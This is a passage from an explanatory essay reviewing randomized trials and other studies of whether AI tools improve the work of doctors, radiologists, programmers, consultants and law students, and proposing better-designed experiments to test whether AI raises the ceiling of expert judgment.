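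Access to AI improved the doctors' scores, but they still did worse than leading models working alone. Some doctors didn't use the AI they had, and those who did exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. Many left out appropriate recommendations the AI had made.

Wu and colleagues then calculated that if the doctors had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' original plans and GPT-5.4's contributions to the conversations. This is the best sign in these trials that doctors still know things the AI leaves out. It doesn't show synergy, because no doctor worked this way and the AI might have done better alone with the full case and a good prompt. Combining plans by a fixed rule is also a simple form of hybridization.

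### Whether experienced doctors gain as much

Most of these trials report averages, but a few report results for senior and junior doctors separately. Seniority is a rough measure of skill, though often the best one available.

In the trial of 50 doctors, the adjusted gain from GPT-4 was 0.5 points for attendings and 3 for residents, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero. Everett and colleagues found that years of experience made no significant difference to scores. These samples are too small to show that seniors gain as much as juniors, but they don't show that AI narrows the gap between them either.

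The clearest comparison comes from *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, in which 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases of rare bone and joint disease, then diagnosed them again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mid-level doctors' accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and senior doctors' from 59% to 83%. The seniors gained slightly less in percentage points, but their odds of being right rose about 3.5 times, compared with 3 times for mid-level doctors. The study found no significant difference between the groups in how much AI helped. No group took a second look without AI, so rereading may account for some of the improvement, but a gain of nearly 25 points is hard to explain by rereading alone.

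AI could plausibly raise the ceiling in rare disease diagnosis, because there are thousands of rare diseases and no doctor can know them all. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 84 doctors from 28 hospitals to diagnose cases with internet search alone or with search plus their model, RaDaR. The model raised accuracy by 21 percentage points.

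Researchers also ran RaDaR on the past records of 113 patients, visit by visit. In 61% of cases, it listed the final diagnosis before doctors had recorded any suspicion of it. Its average lead across all patients was just under two months. But the model could list up to ten diseases at each visit, and nobody had to order tests for the wrong ones. At the time, doctors might not have been able to tell the correct diagnosis from the false leads listed with it.

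Whether AI improves specialists' judgment depends largely on who judges the results. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) had nine general cardiologists assess the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist used Google's experimental system AMIE and another worked without it. Subspecialists who didn't know which assessments were assisted preferred the assisted one 47% of the time and the unassisted one 33% of the time, and found clinically significant errors in 13% of assisted assessments and 24% of unassisted ones.

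The general cardiologists were already specialists, so AMIE helped more than beginners. The trial shows AI moving good doctors towards the ceiling, but subspecialists set that standard, and the trial did not test whether AMIE could help them.

A doctor can also add information that the AI lacks. AMIE concluded that two measurements of how well a patient's heart was pumping contradicted each other, but it had no access to the dates. A cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the two scans.

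Novices can gain far more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 78% of the diagnoses students made with AI were correct, compared with 32% of those made without it. In one case, 85% of the students with AI found the right answer, and none of the others did. A result like that among leading rheumatologists would be strong evidence that AI raises the ceiling of expert judgment.

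### Radiologists

Radiologists worked with AI before chatbots existed, usually with systems that estimate how likely a scan is to show a given disease. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested professional radiologists on chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not do so consistently.

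The paper attributes this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as more independent than they were. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate clues would be. The paper concludes that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to both.

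Averages also hide large differences between individuals. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that AI helped some and made others worse. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit, so a hospital can't safely assume its most senior radiologists will use AI well. Radiologists who did worse alone did not consistently gain more, which counts against the simple view that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger doctors.

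The format of the AI's advice also had a large effect on doctors' accuracy in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Doctors given a language model's standard answer to radiology cases were 5 points more accurate than those without advice, and those given a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, though neither gain was statistically clear.

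The strongest evidence of benefit in imaging comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of the scans and two read the riskiest, with the AI's findings to help them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among about 80,000 women, screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.1 without it, and required 44% fewer readings.

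Finding more cancers is not always an improvement, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's later results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, therefore report the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI did not make the rate meaningfully worse.

MASAI shows that a screening programme can become faster and find more cancers at the same time, but not that the best radiologists became better at reading scans. The programme changed both who read which scans and what they saw when reading them, and nobody tested the AI alone. An excellent radiologist might have gained a lot from the AI's marks or nothing at all.

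### From written cases to patients

A written case leaves out much of what makes diagnosis hard. Someone has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and decided what was worth writing down. Everett and colleagues note that their cases did not test these skills, and that language models may have an advantage because they were trained on many similar cases. Brodeur and colleagues add that doctors use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is.

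These omissions probably favor the AI alone over a doctor working with AI, because the doctor could supply the missing observations. A pair that only matches the AI on vignettes might therefore outperform it with real patients. The pair could also do worse than the AI alone if doctors are too busy to use its advice. Vignette studies can't settle either possibility.

Simulated consultations are closer to real practice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 75% of consultations with live AI assistance and 65% without it.

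The largest tests with real patients took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and often work without a doctor to consult. AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks their notes during each visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the officer can choose to read, and red for a serious concern the officer must acknowledge.

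*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which funded the study, and others worked for Penda.

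In the first month, clinicians who could see the tool's red alerts corrected only slightly more of the problems than colleagues whose alerts stayed hidden. The effect grew after Penda coached its staff, appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. During the study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert also fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the errors, or at least to write notes that didn't trigger alerts.

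A separate randomized trial tested whether AI Consult improved patients' outcomes. For *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool but was still compatible with no effect.

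Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records did rate the assisted clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often. There are two ways to reconcile this with the result for patients. Better notes may have made the same care look better, or the care may have improved without changing what happened to most patients over two weeks. Only about 2% of treatments failed, which left little room for improvement. The researchers cite a calculation that it would take more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths.

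The clinicians also often followed good advice only partly or not at all. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. This looks like the same under-reliance that Wu and colleagues found among American doctors using a much stronger model.

In a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri said the tool had helped her detect a baby's heart defect that she would have missed "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the defect. This is evidence about how AI affects the minimum standard of care rather than the judgment of the best doctors, though help of this kind may be worth more to patients than any improvement at the top of the profession.

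### A trial that could test the best diagnosticians

None of these trials selected doctors for being exceptionally good at diagnosis. A trial that did would first need to test doctors on two sets of difficult cases and keep only those who did well on both, so that fewer got in through luck. It would then give them new cases, hard enough that they would be expected to solve about half without AI. The correct answers should come from biopsies, genetic tests or what later happened to the patient, because a panel of experts cannot reliably mark answers that are better than its own.

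The researchers would randomly assign these doctors to work with AI or to spend the same time taking a second look without it. They would also have the AI diagnose the same cases alone, with the best instructions available. The scoring should penalize wrong diagnoses in every group, so that listing many diagnoses is no advantage.

Such a trial would have to be larger than it sounds. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of answers needed in each group is about

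7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, each group needs about 384 answers. Answers from the same doctor tend to resemble each other, which roughly doubles the number if each doctor does 20 cases and the correlation between their answers is 0.05. That means about 38 doctors per group, or 76 in all. If only the top tenth qualify, the researchers would have to test about 760 doctors to find them.

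Hospitals that specialize in undiagnosed illness could run a version with real patients. They could randomly choose which unsolved cases their specialists review with AI, give the others an equally long review without it, and count the diagnoses that later tests confirm. Good doctors have already failed to solve these cases, so if the specialists solved clearly more of them with AI, it would have raised the ceiling of their judgment.

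## Experienced programmers working with AI

Programming leaves better records than medicine. Developers log every change to a program, colleagues review many of those changes, and automated tests check whether the code works. Researchers can therefore run experiments on real work instead of written cases. Most of these experiments have measured developers' speed or output, and only a few have tested whether good programmers write better software with AI.

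### METR's trial of early 2025

An's example of developers who took longer with AI but thought they had been faster comes from the best-known experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers to work on their own open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for five years on average. They were probably among the best people anywhere to work on that code.

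Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Defining the tasks before the coin flip mattered because people with AI may write longer code or split one job into several, which would look like extra productivity in a count of lines or finished jobs.

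The 246 tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about the effect of AI.

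Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI did worse in them.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.
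- It lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors had about each project.

The trial was too small to confirm any of these explanations individually. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the rest, which makes unfamiliarity with the tool a less convincing explanation.

One participant, the only active maintainer of a million-line project that imitates a web browser, later described nine tasks done with AI and ten without. Agents writing tests ignored conventions they could have copied from neighbouring files, so the maintainer had to keep checking their work. One model kept adding a constant that isn't in the official web standard, with a made-up value. The maintainer still found repetitive jobs more fun with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a game. That enjoyment may partly explain why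 developers thought they were working faster.

The trial measured how long each change took, with developers counting the hours until their project accepted it, including any revisions reviewers asked for. The projects had strict standards, and the researchers saw no clear difference in quality between work done with and without AI. But an excellent change and a barely acceptable one counted the same, so the trial could not have detected a rise in the ceiling of expert judgment.

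### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025 and published the results the following February. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time per task with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time (−15% to +9%). Both results suggest that AI saved time, but neither rules out no effect.

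METR doesn't trust these figures and thinks the real savings were probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

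A study can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and eight hours on each of the other two, cutting the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the researchers measure a drop from 80 hours to 72, a saving of 10%.

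Task time had also become harder to measure. Some developers ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and struggled to say how long any one task had taken. Others told METR that the quality of their finished work, including the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. If so, the work done with AI was no longer equivalent to the work done without it, and comparing their times is less meaningful.

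METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In one, METR (2026) took 5,305 sessions that seven of its staff had with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used an AI model to estimate how long the tasks would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings varied from person to person, from a factor of about 1.5 to a factor of 13. The researcher considers these estimates a soft upper limit on the true benefit.

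METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates for value were only 1.4 to 2 times. The two can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR could inspect the public work of two people who claimed some of the largest gains, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

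Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a METR note that some colleagues dispute, Kwa (2026) used this figure to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good as it used to be.

### Whether the code is any better

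*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of that assumption. The experiment had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting programs to new developers, who had to extend them without AI. If AI had made the code confusing or badly organized, the second group should have struggled with it.

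The new developers took about as long to extend the AI-assisted code as the other code, and the quality of their results was not significantly different. The original AI users had finished about 31% sooner at the median, with no clear sign that they had made the code harder for others to work on. Habitual AI users may have written slightly better code, but the evidence for this was uncertain. The experiment took place in late 2024, mostly before autonomous coding agents, and adding one feature is too routine a task to show whether AI helps excellent developers design better systems.

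Borg and colleagues also describe a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which about 100 people solved programming exercises. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the developer types, finished 42% faster and wrote code with fewer bugs. The least proficient programmers benefited most, so the experiment is better evidence that AI helps weaker programmers than that it raises the best work experts can do.

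Studies of longer use are less reassuring, though they aren't randomized. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) followed open-source projects that adopted Cursor. According to the summary in *Agentic Much?* (2026), the projects sped up for the first two months, while their code became more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic checkers over time. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that links AI adoption to more rework and more review effort.

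*What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports on a study by the economist Suproteem Sarkar, in which companies merged 39% more code changes after Cursor's agent became the default. They were no more likely to undo those changes in the following six months. That suggests the extra code wasn't obviously broken, but code can be hard to maintain for years without anyone undoing it.

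Developers may also understand their programs less well. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half of the tools were agents that edited the code directly, and half were chatbots that gave only short, generic examples, so students had to write most of the code themselves. Students with the agent produced more accurate programs but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When they later extended their programs without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, and that advantage came from starting with a better program.

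With the agent, weaker students also submitted programs as accurate as those of stronger students, but understood their own programs less well. A manager who looked only at the programs could not have told which students were able to check them. Experts may keep a better grasp than students of code they didn't write, but if experts have the same problem, it would be harder to find suitable human overseers.

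According to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers, review is already a bottleneck. After developers had adopted autocomplete and then both kinds of agent, the number of changes they recorded rose by 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%. The economists think releases lagged because people still have to review, combine and release the code, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work.

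They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code and the human effort that follows it, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a simplified version of their model that gives the two equal weight,

output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³]^(−1/3),

with both starting at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If this is roughly right, faster code-writing mainly increases the demand for experts' judgment. Demirer and colleagues could not measure quality directly, but they found that people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased, despite a broad rise in the number of new apps.

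### Juniors with autocomplete, experts with agents

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, provides the largest randomized evidence on who benefits. It analyses experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave a random subset of 4,867 developers early access to GitHub Copilot. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 points, so the true increase could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

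Walsh reports in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* that output rose by 27% to 39% among junior developers and recent hires, and by 8% to 13% among senior ones. Juniors were also more likely to use the AI tool, which accounts for some of the gap. The researchers never saw the code, so they could not tell whether its quality had improved. Borg and colleagues describe a smaller trial at Google that found the opposite pattern in speed, with senior developers faster than juniors when both used AI.

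Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) seems to show an advantage for experts. The company analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a Claude model to rate how well each user understood the task. Expertise meant knowledge of the problem, so an accountant who had never written Python could count as an expert on a script for reconciling accounts. A session was a "verified success" if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, that the user had achieved their goal. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

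When a session ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. The agent also took about 12 actions per instruction from experts, compared with five for novices. But most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, and deep expertise added little more. People in software jobs did only slightly better than people in other occupations. These results suggest that users need to be competent, but they are weak evidence that agents especially benefit the most skilled users.

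The same kind of model rated both the users' expertise and the sessions' success from the same transcripts. Giving precise instructions and catching mistakes makes a user look like an expert, and may also make the session look more successful. The analysis could not track whether anyone used the code after the session.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Cui and colleagues measured how much developers' output changed when they got AI. Anthropic compared people who all had AI, and the experts would probably have outperformed the novices without it too. Suppose an agent raises novices' success rate from 2% to 15% and experts' from 25% to 33%. Experts still succeed more than twice as often, but novices have gained more.

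The tools also require different skills. With code completion, the developer decides what to write and the tool suggests the next few lines. This saves typing and looking things up, and junior developers have more to look up. With an agent, the developer has to define the problem, divide it into parts, notice when the agent takes a bad approach, and judge the result. In Anthropic's data, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

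A study of 19 developers using Cursor supports this explanation. *Agentic Much?* reports that those who split a task into parts did better than those who handed over the whole task. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) adds that the main obstacle was that the agent lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, which an experienced developer can supply. Schulz, writing for the company that makes Cursor, says in *The productivity impact of coding agents* that Sarkar also found that experienced developers planned more before coding.

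Expertise doesn't guarantee a bigger gain. It helps a developer direct an agent, but it also makes the developer's unaided work harder to improve on, as METR's first trial showed. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers using newer agents and found the largest increases in merged code among the most junior and most senior engineers. One engineer thought the tools suited senior developers, "who can break work down into smaller chunks" and then review the results. The researchers warn that their count of merged changes may miss declines in quality, and that the newest employees may have merged more code because they were settling into the job.

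Agents let people attempt work they would previously have avoided. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found that in the month developers adopted Claude Code, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9 beforehand. This fits Engelbart's idea that better tools extend what a person can achieve. But the paper describes the increase as a change in what developers can produce, not in their skill, and many programmers already work well in those languages. The finding doesn't show that anyone can now build better software than the best specialists could.

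### Giving everyone the same number of hours

The developers in METR's study could stop as soon as their work was acceptable. To test whether AI improves software, researchers could instead fix the hours and let the quality vary. They might ask excellent developers to design and build a demanding system, such as one that has to keep working when parts of its network fail. One randomly chosen group would work for 40 hours without AI, and another would work for 40 hours with the best available agents. A third group would also have the agents but could stop earlier if they thought the system was good enough. The agents would also build the system alone.

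Reviewers who didn't know which group had built a system would look for design flaws, and researchers would count how many hidden tests it failed. Several months later, new developers would add features that nobody had mentioned at the start, as in the second stage of Borg and colleagues' experiment. Half of them should work with AI, since most maintenance is now done that way. The other half should work without it, to show whether people can still understand the code themselves.

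If the group with AI built better systems in the same 40 hours, AI would have improved the quality of expert work. If that group did no better, but the group that could stop early built equally good systems in 15 hours, the benefit would be speed. The developers' judgment would deserve some of the credit only if their systems also beat the ones the agents built alone.

Giving every developer the same task would stop them from withholding the jobs on which AI helps most, but it would not bring in those who refuse to work without AI. METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more of them to spend a week working without it.

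## Lawyers, consultants and forecasters working with AI

Lawyers, consultants and analysts mostly produce advice. No automated test can show whether a legal memo or a business plan is good, so most trials rely on people to grade the work. Forecasting is an exception, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. But the best-known evidence about which workers gain most from AI comes from customer service, where employers measure everyone's performance closely.

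### The best customer-service agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by online chat for a large US software company. The company introduced an AI assistant built on GPT-3, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. It suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Managers mostly decided who got it first, so the researchers compared how results changed for agents who had the assistant and for those who did not yet have it.

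Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, and the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. (People often quote the 2023 version of the study, which covered 5,179 agents and put the gains at 14% on average and 34% for novice and less skilled agents.) The best agents handled slightly more chats per hour, but they resolved a slightly smaller share of them and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Both declines were statistically significant.

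The likely reason is how the developers trained the assistant. They used the company's past chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers, so the assistant passed the best agents' habits on to everyone else. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. For the best agents, the assistant mostly suggested methods they already used, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these suggestions distracted them or tempted them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. Top agents followed more suggestions over time, even though the quality of their chats had slipped. That could also hurt later versions of the assistant, which would have fewer original solutions to learn from.

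Regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern. The researchers ranked agents partly on resolution rate and customer satisfaction, so the top fifth probably included some who had recently been lucky. Averaging the rankings over three months reduces this problem. The researchers also checked that problems resolved per hour rose among the top third of agents, where regression alone would have produced a fall. But that check doesn't cover the two measures of quality, so the small decline among the best agents may partly be regression to the mean.

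Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. When outages cut off its suggestions, agents who had used it for a few months and had followed its advice closely from the start still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. Outages were rare, though, and the researchers could not tell whether these faster chats solved the customers' problems.

An assistant that imitates the best agents is unlikely to raise the ceiling. The study supports the levelling view for that kind of AI, but it provides much less evidence about a model that can diagnose a software fault better than any agent.

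### Consultants at an elite firm

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* tested people closer to the top of their profession. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which accepts about 1% of applicants. They first did one task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to continue without it, to use GPT-4, or to use GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts.

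About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do such tasks well from simple instructions. Graders scored the work from 1 to 10, and the average was 4.4 for consultants without AI, 5.7 for those with GPT-4, and 5.9 for those who also had the introduction. Consultants with AI also completed 12% more of the tasks and worked 25% faster.

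The paper's statistics imply that a randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 would outscore a randomly chosen one without it about 93% of the time. So AI put the typical consultant above almost everyone working unaided, rather than just bringing weaker consultants up to their colleagues' usual standard. On these tasks, that is evidence against the levelling view. But none of the three groups tested GPT-4 working alone, and the researchers had picked tasks that it did well, so much of the quality may have come from the model rather than the consultants.

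The difference between the often-quoted gains, 43% for the lower half of consultants and 17% for the upper half, is less informative than it looks. Both figures compare AI users' scores on the first task with their scores on the later ones, and first scores were a poor guide to later ones. A consultant who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher afterwards.

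Suppose the two halves had averaged 5 and 4 on the first task. If the later tasks were equally hard, we would expect the halves to score about 4.6 and 4.4 on them without AI. An AI that added 1.4 points to everyone's score would raise those averages to about 6.0 and 5.8, which would look like gains of 20% and 45% over the first task. That is close to the published split, even though the AI helped both halves equally. The starting averages are invented, but the example shows that regression to the mean could account for most of the apparent compression. It also suggests that the stronger consultants gained more than 17% from AI.

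AI assistance can also widen the gap between high and low performers. The paper cites an experiment by Otis and colleagues with small-business owners in Kenya, in which high performers benefited from AI advice and low performers tended to do worse when they followed it.

The other 373 BCG consultants got a problem that the researchers had designed to mislead GPT-4. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in interview notes changed the answer.

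| Group | Correct recommendation | Average rating for coherence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with introduction to prompting | 60.0% | 7.3 |

Consultants who got an introduction to prompting seem to have done worse than those who got AI alone, though the evidence for a difference is weak. Both AI groups spent less time on the problem than consultants without AI, and their reports were more persuasive, even when the recommendation was wrong. Like a client reading a consultant's report, the graders did not know the right answer.

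This was a single problem, chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. It shows that AI can lower the accuracy of very capable people, but not how often it does so. A 2026 model might well notice the clue in the interviews. Because both sets of tasks resembled their ordinary work, the consultants had little warning of which one GPT-4 would fail.

### Doing a data scientist's job

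Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, tested whether AI could help BCG consultants do work outside their own field. In the spring of 2024, 487 consultants completed two of three data science tasks, each meant to take 90 minutes. Half of the original recruits had been assigned to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and were trained in it. The other half were trained to use Google and websites that programmers commonly use. As a benchmark, the researchers used the average performance of 44 BCG data scientists who did the tasks without AI.

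| Task | Consultants without ChatGPT | Consultants with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to clean and analyse data | 63 points below data scientists | 14 points below |
| Understanding statistics and machine learning | 32 points below | 12 points below |
| Predicting football results | 43 points below | 26 points below |

On the coding task, the gap between the ChatGPT group and the data scientists could have been due to chance. With ChatGPT, consultants who could already code came within 5 points of the data scientists on both coding and statistics. Consultants with the least coding experience gained the most on those two tasks, but some knowledge of the field still helped.

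The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own. The consultants' results with it therefore look like synergy, but well below the ceiling, because the consultants were approaching a standard that ordinary data scientists already met without AI. To find out whether AI could raise that standard, the researchers would have had to give ChatGPT to the data scientists too.

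In a later test without ChatGPT, the consultants who had used it answered technical questions no better than the comparison group. They had also become worse at predicting which problems GPT-4 could solve. A few hours of work under time pressure is a poor way to learn statistics, so the result doesn't rule out learning over a longer period. But it does mean that a manager couldn't safely have these consultants check a data scientist's work.

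### Law students whose good memos got worse

Early trials with law students had results much like those of the customer-service study. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) had students take law exams with and without GPT-4. The model helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. Students at the bottom of the class gained a great deal, while stronger students did worse with GPT-4 than without it.

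Newer tools have improved quality more than GPT-4, which Choi and colleagues found mainly increased speed. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview and Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources it retrieves, and found that both significantly improved students' work. On the American Arbitration Association podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* (2026), Schwarcz said the newer tools helped everyone, including high performers. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that some high performers did worse because they used the AI too passively. Both accounts can be right if strong students improved on average but a few did not.

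Accuracy may be easier to improve when the job is to check documents against known requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing debt cases that creditors can win because the debtor never responded. The tool made reviewers faster and more accurate. That matters to debtors, but this kind of work doesn't separate great lawyers from good ones.

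In 2026 Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz published a trial in which AI seems to have made strong work worse. They gave about 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota an unfamiliar problem in property law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the trial's four stages and identifies the AI as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Stage | Time limit | First group | Second group |
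|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo summarizing the law from five sources | 75 minutes | AI | No AI |
| Answer six questions from memory | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the law to a client's case | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | AI | AI |

AI improved the first memo by 50% to 70%, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The students who had used it also wrote better second memos, when neither group had AI. Schwarcz thinks AI had given them a better understanding of the law. But the two groups scored about the same on questions answered from memory, averaging 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers according to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. Students could also consult their first memo while writing the second, so the AI group may simply have had better notes. That would fit the researchers' finding that the advantage disappeared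 once they accounted for the quality of the first memo.

The worrying result came from the revision stage, where the weakest memos gained nearly two points and the strongest lost as many as eight. Everyone used AI to revise, so we can't yet tell whether AI harmed the best students or whether another 20 minutes of tired editing would have had the same effect without it.

Regression to the mean probably explains part of the drop, though less than it would if students had written a new memo. A student who happened to think of a good argument still has it in the draft, so only the luck in the grading disappears. If 80% of the variation in grades reflects real differences between memos, a memo graded 15 points above average would score about 3 points lower, on average, if new graders marked it unchanged. A loss of eight points is the extreme case, and the researchers describe "a modest deterioration"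 in many of the memos.

Some real harm is still plausible. Schwarcz suspects that the AI subtly made the students' wording less precise, and that they were too tired and rushed to notice. He calls this speculation, but it would explain why careful drafts declined most, since they had more precision to lose. The students were free to hand in their original drafts, so if the revisions were truly worse, the best students failed to recognize that their own version was better. That would be a failure of judgment, but it came at the end of a three-hour experiment and might not occur when people are rested.

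The researchers could test this by having a random half of the students revise without AI, then asking new graders to mark every draft and revision without knowing which was which. If the strongest memos lost more marks when revised with AI than without it, the harm would be real.

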